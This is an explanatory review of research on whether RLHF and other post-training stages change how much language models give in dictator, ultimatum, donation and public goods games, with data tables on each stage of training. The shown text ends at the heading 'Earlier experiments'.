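# Does RLHF reduce a language model's tendency to give money in economic games, and how strong is the evidence?

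## What counts as giving money, and what does RLHF change in a model?

Economists measure generosity with games in which a player can give money to someone else and end up with less. Participants usually play with strangers for real money, and the experimenter records how much each gives up. In the last few years, researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games. A researcher gives the model the rules in a prompt, and the model replies with a number or an option, which counts as its move.

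A language model is first trained to predict text, and its developers then train it further to be a helpful assistant. The best-known part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and the training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. In some comparisons, models give less after the further training than before it, although one might expect RLHF to increase giving because people tend to approve of sharing. Whether the change can be attributed to RLHF depends a good deal on which game a study uses and which two models it compares.

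### The games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another, who must accept the division. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave a model 100 points and its partner none, then asked how many points the model would give. The giving share is the percentage of the available money that a player gives away, so a dictator who gives 30 of the 100 points has a giving share of 30%. The dictator gets nothing in return, so a player who cares only about their own points gives zero. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, see the recipient's lack of choice as the game's great advantage, because the gift then reflects the dictator's preferences and doesn't depend on a guess about the other player.

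The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers part of the sum, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing. That makes the offer a poor measure of generosity, because a selfish proposer may also offer more to avoid a refusal. Suppose a proposer with 100 points expects the other player to accept 40 for certain but to accept 10 only half the time. Offering 40 leaves the proposer with 60. Offering 10 leaves either 90 or nothing, which is 45 on average. A completely selfish proposer would therefore offer 40.

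Real proposers face roughly this situation. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) summarise evidence that people often refuse offers below 20% of the total and that proposers offer around 40% on average, more than dictators give. In their own tests of ten assistants, DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing as a dictator. As a proposer, its most common offer was a single rupee, but it frequently offered more, and its written reasoning contains explicit estimates of how little it could offer without risking a refusal. Some studies make the model the responder instead. Li and Shirado, for instance, asked for the smallest offer the model would accept, which measures willingness to punish an unfair proposer and involves no giving.

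In a donation game, each player either keeps their money or pays a cost so that others receive a benefit. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study that follows models through successive stages of training, uses a version with three players who start with 2 points each. In one setting, a donor pays 0.6 points and each of the other two players receives 0.6. If only one player donates, the donor finishes with 1.4 points and the others with 2.6. If everyone donates, everyone finishes with 2.6, compared with 2 if nobody does.

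A public goods game has the same tension, with a common pot. Players keep their money or put it into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Li and Shirado's version has four players and a multiplier of 2, so each point contributed returns 0.5 to every player. The contributor loses 0.5 overall, and each of the other three gains 0.5. If each player starts with 100 points, they all end with 200 if everyone contributes everything and 100 if no one contributes. But a player who keeps their points while the other three contribute everything ends with 250. Whatever the others do, a player who contributes 100 points ends with 50 fewer than if they had kept them.

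In the trust game, both players can give money. An investor with 10 points may send some to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies that amount (by three, say), and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends 5, the trustee has 15. If the trustee returns 7, the investor finishes with 12 and the trustee with 8. Sending money is partly a gamble on getting more back. The trustee's return looks more like a gift, though it also repays a favour. Liu and colleagues use an unusual version with one investor and two trustees. The trustees state at the same time what they would do if the investor invested. The study's score averages all three players, so it mostly reflects the trustees.

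Results from these games come in different units. When the model can only pay or not pay, researchers usually report a cooperation rate, the percentage of decisions in which it paid. A cooperation rate of 30% means the model paid in full three times out of ten, while a dictator gift of 30% means it gave away 30 of its 100 points every time. In a single round of the public goods game, a contribution leaves the contributor with less money, but over many rounds it can be an investment if it keeps the other players contributing. The one-shot dictator game avoids both complications and has the best data on human players.

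### How much people give

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of published dictator games found that people gave away 28.3% of the money on average across 616 games. Capraro and colleagues later gathered instructions and results from 38 articles covering 12 countries. People gave an average of 29.2% in the 69 standard conditions available before 2021, and 30.6% in the full set of 94 conditions, which includes newer experiments. A gift of just under 30% is therefore a reasonable human yardstick.

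Few people give the average amount, though. In the conditions for which Capraro and colleagues had the full distribution of answers, 34.7% of people gave nothing, 25.9% gave exactly half and 8.5% gave everything. A model that gave 29 points every time would match the human mean but behave like very few people. Average giving also varied between experiments, from 12% in one Spanish condition to almost 60% in one American condition.

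This benchmark applies only under the standard rules. In eight conditions that also let dictators take money from the other player, the average gift fell to minus 16.7%, meaning that dictators took money on average. (According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, a 2014 re-analysis found a sizeable effect of the option to take, where Engel had reported none, but confirmed the rest of his work.) Wording also affects giving. When dictators could only give everything or nothing, and only the verb in the instructions changed, the share who acted generously ranged from 5% with "boost" to 29% with "steal". Anyone who compares a model with "the human figure" therefore needs to know which game and wording produced it.

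### What each stage of training rewards

Every assistant begins as a base model, which is trained only to give a high probability to the text that comes next in a very large collection of writing. Writing about money games presumably includes generous players, stingy ones and textbook passages explaining why a rational player gives nothing. This training doesn't make a base model favour any of them beyond how often each appears in such a context.

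In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on written examples of the answers an assistant should give. It still learns to match text, so it picks up the content of these examples as well as their tone. If the examples are full of careful step-by-step calculation, some of that habit may carry over to a question about sharing 100 points, even if no example mentions a game.

Preference training comes next, and it instead rewards the model for giving the answer that someone judges the better of two. In RLHF, the model produces more than one answer to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of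 comparisons but has no reward model and no loop of generating and scoring answers. It directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods keep the model fairly close to where it started, which limits how far its answers can shift.

Unless the comparisons happen to include choices about keeping or giving money, RLHF does not reward either one, and any effect on giving is a side effect. The direction of that effect is not obvious from the method, because researchers describe what RLHF rewards in different ways. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, describe the approved answers as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, which would suggest more giving. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, say that RLHF aims at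 user engagement, which suggests nothing in particular about a dictator game.

After RLHF, many developers use further reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions or following instructions exactly. This kind of training produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Liu and colleagues follow one model, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages, and find that a round of instruction-following training after RLHF raises cooperation again. A researcher who tested only the final release could not see what RLHF had done on its own.

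Post-training is all the training that follows the base model: SFT, preference training and later reinforcement learning. Researchers often call all of it "alignment" or even "RLHF", which causes much of the confusion about giving.

### Which model against which

Suppose a base model gives 50% in a dictator game, then 38% after SFT and 41% after preference training. These numbers are invented, but the figure for people, 29%, is real. The finished assistant gives 12 percentage points more than people but 9 points less than its base model, even though preference training raised its giving by 3 points. A paper could accurately use any of these comparisons as its headline result.

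The comparison of an assistant with humans is the easiest to run, because it needs only a commercial chatbot and a published experiment. Polachek and colleagues compared their ten assistants with villagers in Northeast India who had played the ultimatum game for stakes of up to 20,000 rupees. Four models consistently offered more than the villagers, two offered less, and four went either way depending on the stake. This is useful to know if one wants models to stand in for human subjects. It cannot show what training did, since nobody knows what the same models would have offered before it. (It also concerns ultimatum offers, with all the trouble about refusals, and the original experimenters had deliberately worded their instructions to draw low offers.)

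Comparing an assistant with its own base model comes closer to measuring what RLHF changes. Shapira and colleagues assembled 120 such pairs, each from a single provider, and argue that this restriction isolates the effect of alignment, which is true if "alignment" means post-training as a whole. But their aligned models, as they define them, have typically had both SFT and preference training, so a difference within a pair could come entirely from the SFT demonstrations.

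Researchers can isolate the effect of preference training only by comparing a preference-trained model with the SFT model it was trained from. This requires saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, from before and after preference training. Both must belong to the same lineage, the series of checkpoints descended from one base model. A stage effect is the difference in giving between two checkpoints of a lineage, measured with the same prompt and sampling settings. Companies seldom release intermediate checkpoints, so this evidence comes mostly from smaller open models. Liu and colleagues found seven lineages with a base, an SFT and a later checkpoint, ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

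Only two of those seven lineages, InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade, used RLHF in the strict sense. In four others, the later checkpoint comes from DPO, and in the remaining one, a mathematics model, it comes from a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. An average over all seven is therefore evidence about training after SFT, and a claim about RLHF in particular would have to rest on two models.

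### Choosing a move and predicting one

A researcher can ask a model to play a dictator game or to predict how people would play it. Li and Shirado told a model it had 100 points and asked how many it would give. OpenAI's GPT-4o split the points equally in 99% of trials. Capraro and colleagues gave GPT-4 the instructions from real experiments and asked it to imagine 1,000 people from the same country as the participants and estimate how many would make each choice. Its estimates implied an average gift of 42.4%, about 12 percentage points more than the human participants gave. GPT-4 greatly overestimated how many people would give everything (21.6%, compared with 8.5% in the experiments) and underestimated how many would keep everything.

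The 42.4% figure is a prediction about people, and an error in it need not reveal anything about how much GPT-4 itself would give. Capraro and colleagues mention RLHF as one possible cause of the overestimate, but acknowledge that outsiders can't inspect the training closely enough to tell. In a later version of the study, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) report that GPT-4o also overestimates human altruism. GPT-4o therefore both splits money evenly and overestimates how much people give, but a model's giving and its predictions need not match. A model could keep every point for itself and still predict correctly that people give about 30%. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that a model that played a game exactly as theory prescribes would predict people's behavior badly, because people depart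 from the theory.

The largest comparisons of base models with assistants measure how well the models predict human choices. Binz and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to participants' real answers in hundreds of psychology experiments, and found that post-training consistently lowers it. Shapira and colleagues found that base models predicted human moves better in 213 of 235 comparisons drawn from multi-round games, while assistants did better on one-shot games. Neither result shows that training makes models less generous, because a model can miss the human answer by giving either too much or too little, and an accuracy score does not record which.

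The distinction between a choice and a forecast is less clear for a base model. Unlike an assistant, which has learned to treat a question as addressed to it, a base model has only learned to continue text. When the prompt describes a game and stops just before the decision, the model writes whatever would plausibly come next, perhaps the move of some participant in a transcript. Its "choice" may therefore be a kind of forecast, and a drop in giving between the base model and the SFT model could partly reflect a change in what the answer means.

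## Do models give less after each stage of training?

In the most direct comparison available, models give less on average after each stage of training, but nearly all of the drop happens before preference training begins. Liu and colleagues tested three checkpoints from each of their seven model lineages: the base model, the SFT model, and a final checkpoint from the training that followed. When copies of these models played a long donation game together, the base models donated in about 54% of decisions, the SFT models in 14%, and the final checkpoints in 10%. Preference training can therefore account for at most 4 points of the 44-point drop, and with seven lineages it isn't clear that this 4-point difference is more than chance.

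Lineages also varied widely around these averages. The base model gave almost every time in some lineages and almost never in others. In the public goods game, several lineages gave more after training than before.

### How the experiment worked

Each of the 21 checkpoints played seven games, including the donation, public goods and trust games. In the other four, players decide how much to take from a common resource, whether to pay for something everyone will enjoy if at least one player pays, whether to join a project that fails if too few people join, or how large a sum to claim when the lower of two claims earns a bonus. Liu and colleagues varied the costs and benefits within each game to get 84 payoff settings, 12 of them for the donation game and 8 for the public goods game.

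The models played every setting in a one-shot form and a repeated form. The one-shot prompt described a single decision, with no mention of past or future rounds. Each checkpoint answered it 20 times per setting, which makes 240 answers in the donation game. In the repeated form, copies of one checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds, and the researchers ran five such matches per setting. The prompt stated that another round would follow with 99% probability and that the players' goal was a high long-run payoff. Players could see the most recent rounds, up to a limit of either two or forty.

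In both forms, the model wrote a rationale before choosing an action. The temperature was 0.7, so answers varied between runs, and two other sampling settings excluded the least likely words.

The one-shot form tests generosity better than the repeated form, where players aiming for a high long-run payoff may treat a donation as an investment. A selfish player might donate steadily there, and a player who stops donating might be selfish, slow to forgive, or bad at planning.

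The published results are much fuller for repeated games than for one-shot games. For one-shot games, Liu and colleagues report the difference between the SFT model and the final checkpoint in every game, but they give base-model rates for only one lineage, and those rates are averages over several games. They also describe their prompts without printing the exact wording, so readers can't judge whether the wording nudged the models towards one option.

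### The donation game

Versions of the donation game differed mainly in how much a donation benefited the other two players. Each point a donor gave up brought them a combined 2.4 points in the most productive version and 1.1 in the least productive. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which players donated, averaged over the seven lineages, when players could see forty past rounds.

| Points others receive per point given | Base | SFT | Final checkpoint |
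|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 54.3 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| 2.0 | 52.9 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| 1.4 | 53.7 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| 1.1 | 54.3 | 13.4 | 8.7 |

At every level of benefit, the SFT models' donation rate was about 40 percentage points lower than the base models', and the final checkpoints' rate was about 4 points lower than the SFT models'. The base models donated equally often whether a donation did little good or a lot, which is one reason to wonder whether their rate reflects generosity or noise. The trained models' rates varied with the benefit, but only by two or three points across the whole range.

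Giving less left everybody worse off. When a donation takes 0.6 points from the donor and gives 0.6 to each of the other two players, players average 2.32 points per round if all three donate 53% of the time, but 2.05 if they donate 9% of the time.

The results look quite different when the lineages are separated. The next table gives each lineage's average over the four payoff values, calculated from the results that Liu and colleagues print for each value. It includes the public goods game, again with forty rounds visible.

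| Lineage | Training after SFT | Donation: base | SFT | Final | Public goods: base | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | DPO | 99.7 | 10.3 | 4.6 | 99.9 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| Tülu-3 | DPO | 88.9 | 14.3 | 5.9 | 98.5 | 37.7 | 30.0 |
| Zephyr | DPO | 47.8 | 27.4 | 15.0 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 88.9 |
| OLMo-3 | DPO | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 6.8 | 12.6 |
| InternLM2 | RLHF | 42.1 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 39.4 | 46.2 |
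| Nemotron-Cascade | RLHF | 0.7 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 15.5 | 52.9 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeekMath | GRPO on mathematics | 96.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 98.8 | 35.7 | 3.8 |

The seven base models donated 54% of the time on average, but only InternLM2 and Zephyr were anywhere near that rate. Three of the others donated nearly always, and two almost never. After SFT, no model donated more than 31% of the time.

About 90% of the 40-point average fall comes from three lineages (SmolLM2, Tülu-3 and DeepSeekMath) whose base models said yes to nearly everything. The donation rate in each fell by 75 to 89 points after SFT. In the other four lineages, the average rate went from 23% in the base models to 16% after SFT and 13% at the final checkpoint. Excluding the first three would be wrong, because nothing except their results suggests they are faulty.

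SmolLM2's SFT release lists a slightly different base model as its parent, a version with a longer context window, so this comparison isn't strictly between a parent and its child.

The average fall from base to SFT is uncertain mainly because there are only seven lineages and they behave very differently. Sampling noise matters less, since most checkpoints' donation rates varied by less than five points between the five matches, which is tiny next to a fall of 80. The usual 95% interval for the average change, calculated from the table, runs from about -79 to -1 points. It barely excludes zero, and its formula assumes a bell-shaped spread that these clustered numbers clearly don't have. Donations fell in six of the seven lineages. The exception was Nemotron-Cascade, whose base model donated too little for its rate to fall much.

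### The public goods game

The average contribution also fell here, but by about half as much. Players got back between 0.8 and 0.4 of each point they put into the pool, depending on the setting, so the net cost of contributing a point ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. As the cost rose over that range, the contribution rate fell from 59.8% to 57.2% for the base models, from 43.2% to 33.7% for the SFT models, and from 42.2% to 31.4% for the final checkpoints. Training seems to have made the models' contributions more sensitive to cost.

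Results vary even more across lineages in the public goods game than in the donation game. After SFT, contributions again fell by about 60 points in SmolLM2, Tülu-3 and DeepSeekMath, but they rose in InternLM2, Zephyr and Nemotron-Cascade. The rise in Nemotron-Cascade was large, from 15.5% to 52.9%. The average change from base to SFT is about -20 points, with a 95% interval, calculated as before, of -58 to +17. We therefore can't conclude from this experiment that post-training reduces contributions across lineages. In the four lineages whose base models didn't contribute close to 100%, average contributions rose at each stage, from 28% to 38% to 47%.

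The measured effect of a training stage can depend heavily on the choice of game. Between SFT and DPO, Zephyr's donation rate fell from 27% to 15%, while its contribution rate in the public goods game rose from 54% to 89%. Players in both games give up money to benefit others, so a researcher who had tested only one would have drawn a misleading conclusion about DPO's effect on this model.

The remaining games are less relevant to giving, but they help show the range of results. When players chose how much to take from a common resource, the average rate of restraint dropped from 65% in the base models to 31% after SFT and 23% at the final checkpoint. In the claims game, both players do well if both claim a high amount, but each is tempted to undercut the other. The trained models looked more cooperative in this game. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible claim) to 100 (the highest), base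 models averaged about 40, SFT models 67 and final checkpoints 62.

### What the models could see of the past

These rates all come from matches in which players could see up to forty earlier rounds, a condition that was unfavourable to the trained models.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had already found that a longer record often undermines cooperation. They ran seven models through four games, with matches of up to 500 rounds, and cooperation fell as more history was visible in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In one of the worst cases, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see eighty. The likely explanation is that one player withholds cooperation, perhaps by chance, and the others respond in kind. The incident soon drops out of the prompt when only two rounds are visible, but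 with eighty it stays there much longer, along with every retaliation that followed.

The researchers replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated, to test whether the history's content, and not just the prompt's length, had reduced cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered.

In the newer experiment, Liu and colleagues compared matches with two visible rounds to matches with forty at each training stage, averaging over the six games in which players choose between two options. The longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the base models, 8 points in the SFT models and 11 points at the final checkpoints, although five of the seven base models cooperated slightly more with it. Most of the added sensitivity to history was present after SFT. The further change at the last stage averaged about 3 points, with an interval that includes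 zero. InternLM2, one of the two RLHF lineages, showed the opposite pattern. The longer record lowered cooperation by 7.6 points in its base model, 2.3 in its SFT model and 2.8 in its RLHF model.

Sensitivity to history explains only part of the gap between base and trained models. In the five games where all players face the same two options, SFT models cooperated about 27 points less than base models when players could see forty rounds. The longer history seems to account for roughly 7 of those points, though that figure also includes the trust game, so a gap of about 20 points must already exist when players see only two rounds.

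A separate test complicates this. Copies of a checkpoint play each other, so changing the checkpoint also changes its partners and the history of play. A model may donate less because training changed how it responds to others, or because its partners now give less. To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote records of past play, showed the same ones to every checkpoint and asked for a single decision in round 41. The records ranged from everyone cooperating to nobody cooperating, with several mixed patterns in between.

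Models donated far more often with these records. Averaged over all three stages, the donation rate was 61% when models were told it was the final round and 64% when they were told future rounds were likely. Liu and colleagues don't split these rates by stage, but even if every base model had donated every time, the SFT and final checkpoints would together have to average at least 41% to bring the overall rate up to 61%. They averaged about 12% in the long matches.

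So the very low rates after training are not a fixed trait of these models. Part of the explanation is presumably that the scripted partners were often kinder than those in self-play. The answer format also changed, as the models in this test chose an action without first writing a rationale. That could matter quite a lot, because in *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues found that removing the written reasoning often made the collapse of cooperation less severe.

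In the same earlier study, extra fine-tuning raised cooperation. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a model whose cooperation decayed in all four games, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With eighty rounds visible, its cooperation rate then rose by between 14.7 and 79.3 points, depending on the game, although the training had used only one of the four games. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, regardless of the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model was trained almost entirely on cooperative choices. Still, the result makes it hard to blame supervised fine-tuning as such for the drop in the seven lineages, since its effect must depend partly on the training examples.

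### The last stage on its own

Liu and colleagues report the average change from the SFT model to the final checkpoint over the seven lineages, and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the change varies between lineages. The intervals in the table below are calculated from those figures as the average ± 2.447 × SD/√7, where 2.447 is the value from the t distribution for seven observations.

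| Final checkpoint minus SFT, in points | Average | SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, one-shot | -1.71 | 7.11 | -8.3 to +4.9 |
| Donation game, repeated | -4.21 | 5.51 | -9.3 to +0.9 |
| Public goods game, one-shot | +8.62 | 6.78 | +2.3 to +14.9 |
| Public goods game, repeated | -0.77 | 20.44 | -19.7 to +18.1 |

In one-shot donation games, the last stage of training made no detectable difference. The interval runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of almost 5, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. It rules out a drop close to the 40 points that came with SFT in the repeated game, unless results differ greatly between one-shot and repeated games.

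In the repeated donation game, the average fall is larger and the interval only just includes zero. Donations fell in five of the seven lineages. It is reasonable to suspect a small negative effect, and arguably to take it more seriously than its size suggests, because the SFT models already donated so rarely that they had little room to go lower. Tülu-3 fell by only 8 points at this stage, but that was more than half of its remaining donations. OLMo-3 started at 0.4%, so it could hardly have fallen at all.

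Even so, the fall doesn't look like an effect of RLHF. Of the two lineages that used RLHF in the strict sense, InternLM2 donated 3.7 points more often after it and Nemotron-Cascade 1.7 points less often. The larger falls were in three of the four DPO lineages (6, 8 and 12 points) and in DeepSeekMath. Two RLHF lineages are too few to show that RLHF and DPO have different effects, but their results are weak evidence against the idea that RLHF lowers donations.

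After its mathematics training, which involved no human preferences, DeepSeekMath's contribution rate in the public goods game collapsed from 36% to 4%. That one lineage has a big influence on the average. With it, the last stage changes repeated contributions by -0.8 points, and without it by +4.4. (The donation average barely moves, from -4.2 to -4.0.)

Of the seven games, only the public goods game has a 95% interval for the one-shot difference that excludes zero, and there the final checkpoints gave more. This may not mean that preference training makes models more generous in a single decision, partly because there were seven tests. If the games were independent and there were no real effect in any of them, the chance that at least one interval would exclude zero would be around 30%. The games aren't independent, since the same models played all of them, so that figure is only approximate,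 but the result could still be due to chance.

The second reason to doubt the one-shot gain comes from another of the researchers' tests. They took real records from public goods matches and prompted SFT and final checkpoints for a new decision, sometimes showing the record and sometimes hiding it. When the record was hidden and the prompt said this was the last round, the situation was nearly the same as a one-shot game. Yet the final checkpoints contributed less than the SFT models, at rates of about 47% and 52% implied by the results. When the record was hidden but the prompt said more rounds were likely, the final checkpoints contributed more, 63% against 58%. The payoffs differed a little from those in the main experiment, and the spread across lineages was wide. But if preference training robustly increased one-shot giving, one would expect the increase to survive such a small change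 of prompt.

When the records were visible and further rounds were likely, SFT models contributed 41.9% of the time and final checkpoints 41.4%. Both stages responded to the same past play, so changing partners did not affect the comparison. In this comparison, the last stage of training had no average effect on contributions.

### Seven stages of one lineage

NVIDIA released a checkpoint of its Nemotron-Cascade model after every stage of training, which allows a closer look at RLHF. Liu and colleagues tested all seven checkpoints on a slightly different set of payoffs. The rates below are averages over five games: donation, public goods, the common resource, the volunteer game and the joint project.

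| Checkpoint | One-shot | Repeated, two rounds visible | Repeated, forty rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.4 | 53.8 | 46.0 |
| SFT | 39.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| RLHF | 55.9 | 58.3 | 38.6 |
| Instruction-following | 67.1 | 64.5 | 53.1 |
| Mathematics | 65.8 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Coding | 61.4 | 60.6 | 53.4 |
| Software repair | 62.4 | 62.1 | 52.0 |

In one-shot decisions, SFT lowered cooperation by about 16 points and RLHF raised it by the same amount, back to the base model's level. With two rounds visible, RLHF raised cooperation slightly. With forty rounds visible, SFT made almost no difference and RLHF lowered cooperation by 7 points. The same RLHF training therefore appears to increase or reduce a model's cooperation depending on whether the model is making one decision or playing a long match.

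These swings are well outside sampling noise, since one-shot averages varied by only 3 to 5 points from one draw to the next and each figure is the mean of 20 draws. But they come from one lineage and a single run of each training stage. NVIDIA might have got different numbers if it had repeated RLHF with other comparisons. Averages over five games are also a poor measure of giving. In the joint project, a player who expects the others to join earns more by joining, so joining need not be generous. In the repeated donation game, this lineage hardly gave anything at any of the three stages in the main comparison.

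The largest rise in the long matches came from the instruction-following stage after RLHF. Cooperation went up by 11 points in one-shot play and nearly 15 points with forty rounds visible. The model also almost stopped responding to payoffs. Moving from the most to the least favourable settings lowered cooperation by 0.8 points, compared with 12.6 points for the RLHF model. A kinder model might be expected to respond at least a little to how much good its sacrifice did, so the rise in cooperation may not reflect greater kindness.

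Cooperation was 7 points higher in the finished release than in the base model in one-shot play, and 6 points higher with forty rounds visible. Including the trust game in the average shrinks these differences to about 3 points and zero, respectively.

All the lineages in the main comparison are small models, and much larger assistants may respond differently to the same kinds of training.

### The missing dictator experiment

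None of the seven games is a dictator game. No published study seems to have compared how much a base model and its RLHF-trained descendant give in the same dictator game. That is surprising, given how cheap the experiment would be and how much data exists on how people play the game. The closest substitute is the one-shot donation game, where a donor also takes a guaranteed loss to benefit someone else. But its recipients are donors too, and each player can only pay the full cost or nothing, so it can't detect a model that moves from giving half to giving a third.

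*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a very simple dictator game prompt. It tells the model that it is a decision maker paired with another player, asks how to divide $100, and allows only a whole number as an answer. Two other versions differ only in calling the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The study therefore compares descriptions of the decision maker and does not show how the answer changes between stages of training. Shapira and colleagues did compare base models with assistants, but only on how well they predict human choices.

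In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans measured a model's own giving in the dictator game before and after training, but the training was not RLHF. They used reinforcement learning to maximise the model's payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to exploit its opponent and also became more selfish in the dictator game and on other measures of social preference, none of which were included in the training. This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning on one task can change how much a model gives in another. However, the reward in this experiment favoured selfish play, whereas the human judgements used in RLHF usually concern answers unrelated to dividing money.

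## Why do other studies describe trained assistants as generous?

Other studies describe trained assistants as generous mostly because they compare them with people, or with an imaginary player who cares only about money, and leave out the base models that the assistants came from. Several such studies report that assistants give away more than a person would. A model can give more than people and still give less than it did before training, so these results are not evidence against the idea that RLHF reduces giving.

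### Offers above half

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six assistants in the ultimatum game, using stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. In half of the prompts, the model divided the money on its own behalf, and in the other half it advised a human user. The other player was either a person or another AI model. The researchers ran each combination 50 times and required a short rationale with each answer. In separate prompts, they asked for the smallest share that the responder should accept.

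| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average offer (%) | Smallest acceptable share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 67.9 | 36.3 |
| Mistral | 7 | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 32 | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | not public | 7.5 | 0.2 |

People offer slightly more than 40% on average in this game, so two of the six models were well above people, one was about level and three were below. Araujo and Uhlig call offers above half an "altruistic mode" and think RLHF is the likely cause, because it may over-correct towards politeness. They present this as a conjecture, and their data can't confirm it because they tested no base models. They also don't say how each model was trained, except that all but DeepSeek are "instruct" models, a label used for models trained with SFT alone and for those trained with SFT followed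 by DPO or RLHF.

Their own results give some reasons for doubt. GPT-5 mini is also a trained assistant, and it offered less than a tenth of the money. The two models that offered the most are the two smallest, so their offers may reflect poor play rather than generosity.

The same model could also look generous or stingy depending on whose money was at stake. In the researchers' regression, Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, and about 20% when it advised a human. General politeness learned from RLHF can't explain this gap, because the model is the same in both cases. RLHF could have taught the model to be more careful with a user's money than with its own, which would be reasonable for an assistant. If so, it would be wrong to conclude that RLHF makes models generous.

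Offers also varied with the size of the stake. Llama 3.2 offered around 83% of $10 but only 44% of $10,000, while the share Gemma offered rose from 15% to 32%.

Models may also make high offers to avoid a refusal, and many of their rationales gave this reason. Mistral, for example, recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to improve the chance of ending up with something. This is poor strategy, because hardly anyone would refuse an even split, and Mistral's own minimum acceptable offer as responder averaged 47%. So an offer of 90% could come from generosity or from a bad estimate of the risk of refusal. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's rationale doesn't reliably reveal what produced its offer, so we can't tell from the text which it was. A dictator game would have helped separate the two, because the recipient can't refuse.

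### Ten assistants in both games

Polachek and colleagues ran both games, so their data are more useful for this question than their comparison with Indian villagers suggests. The four assistants that consistently offered more than the villagers in the ultimatum game were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5.

The table below averages over the four stakes the villagers played for, from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The dictator game figures are calculated from the averages Polachek and colleagues report for each stake, most of them based on 300 answers.

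| Player | Dictator gift (%) | Ultimatum offer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 34 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 37 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 |
| Villagers | not tested | 19 |

The models rank quite differently in the two columns. GPT-5.1 made the highest ultimatum offers but was only fifth as a dictator. Kimi K1.5 looks stingier than people in the ultimatum game, yet it gave away more than a third of the money in the dictator game, where the other player has no say. Five of the ten models gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers. That is hard to explain as either generosity or selfishness, because only a proposer risks being refused.

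The human benchmark is unusual too, since the villagers offered only 19%, about half the usual average. Their instructions explained that a proposer who wants as much money as possible should offer the minimum, and the models' prompts included the same passage. GPT-4o's 34% is well above the villagers' average but somewhat below the usual human one.

In the dictator column, five of the ten models are above the usual human average of about 28% and five are below it. That average may be too high a benchmark, because the dictator prompt also told players that giving the minimum would earn them the most, and nobody has reported what people give in a dictator game with that wording. If it halved their gifts, as it seems to have roughly halved ultimatum offers, the benchmark would be near 14% and seven of the ten models would be above it.

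Averages also hide some odd swings between stakes. GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000 (a fifth stake that the villagers never played for). Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly 50% in all 300 answers at 20 rupees and exactly 20% in all 300 at 2,000. A researcher who tested only one stake could have reported either model as fair or as rather mean, depending on the stake.

All the prompts began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, so a model that followed the instruction may have been predicting what a person would do rather than making its own choice. When the researchers repeated the instruction at the end of the ultimatum game prompt, offers rose in seven of the ten models. Some of the generosity may therefore come from the instruction to respond as a human.

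Polachek and colleagues suggest that the models make high offers because they learned fairness from internet text, where people often praise it. Araujo and Uhlig instead attribute generosity to the training that came afterwards. If it comes from internet text, base models should already give a lot, and later training may have had no effect or even reduced giving, whereas if it comes from later training, base models should give less than the assistants. Only testing base models could show which explanation is right, and neither study did this.

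### Earlier experiments

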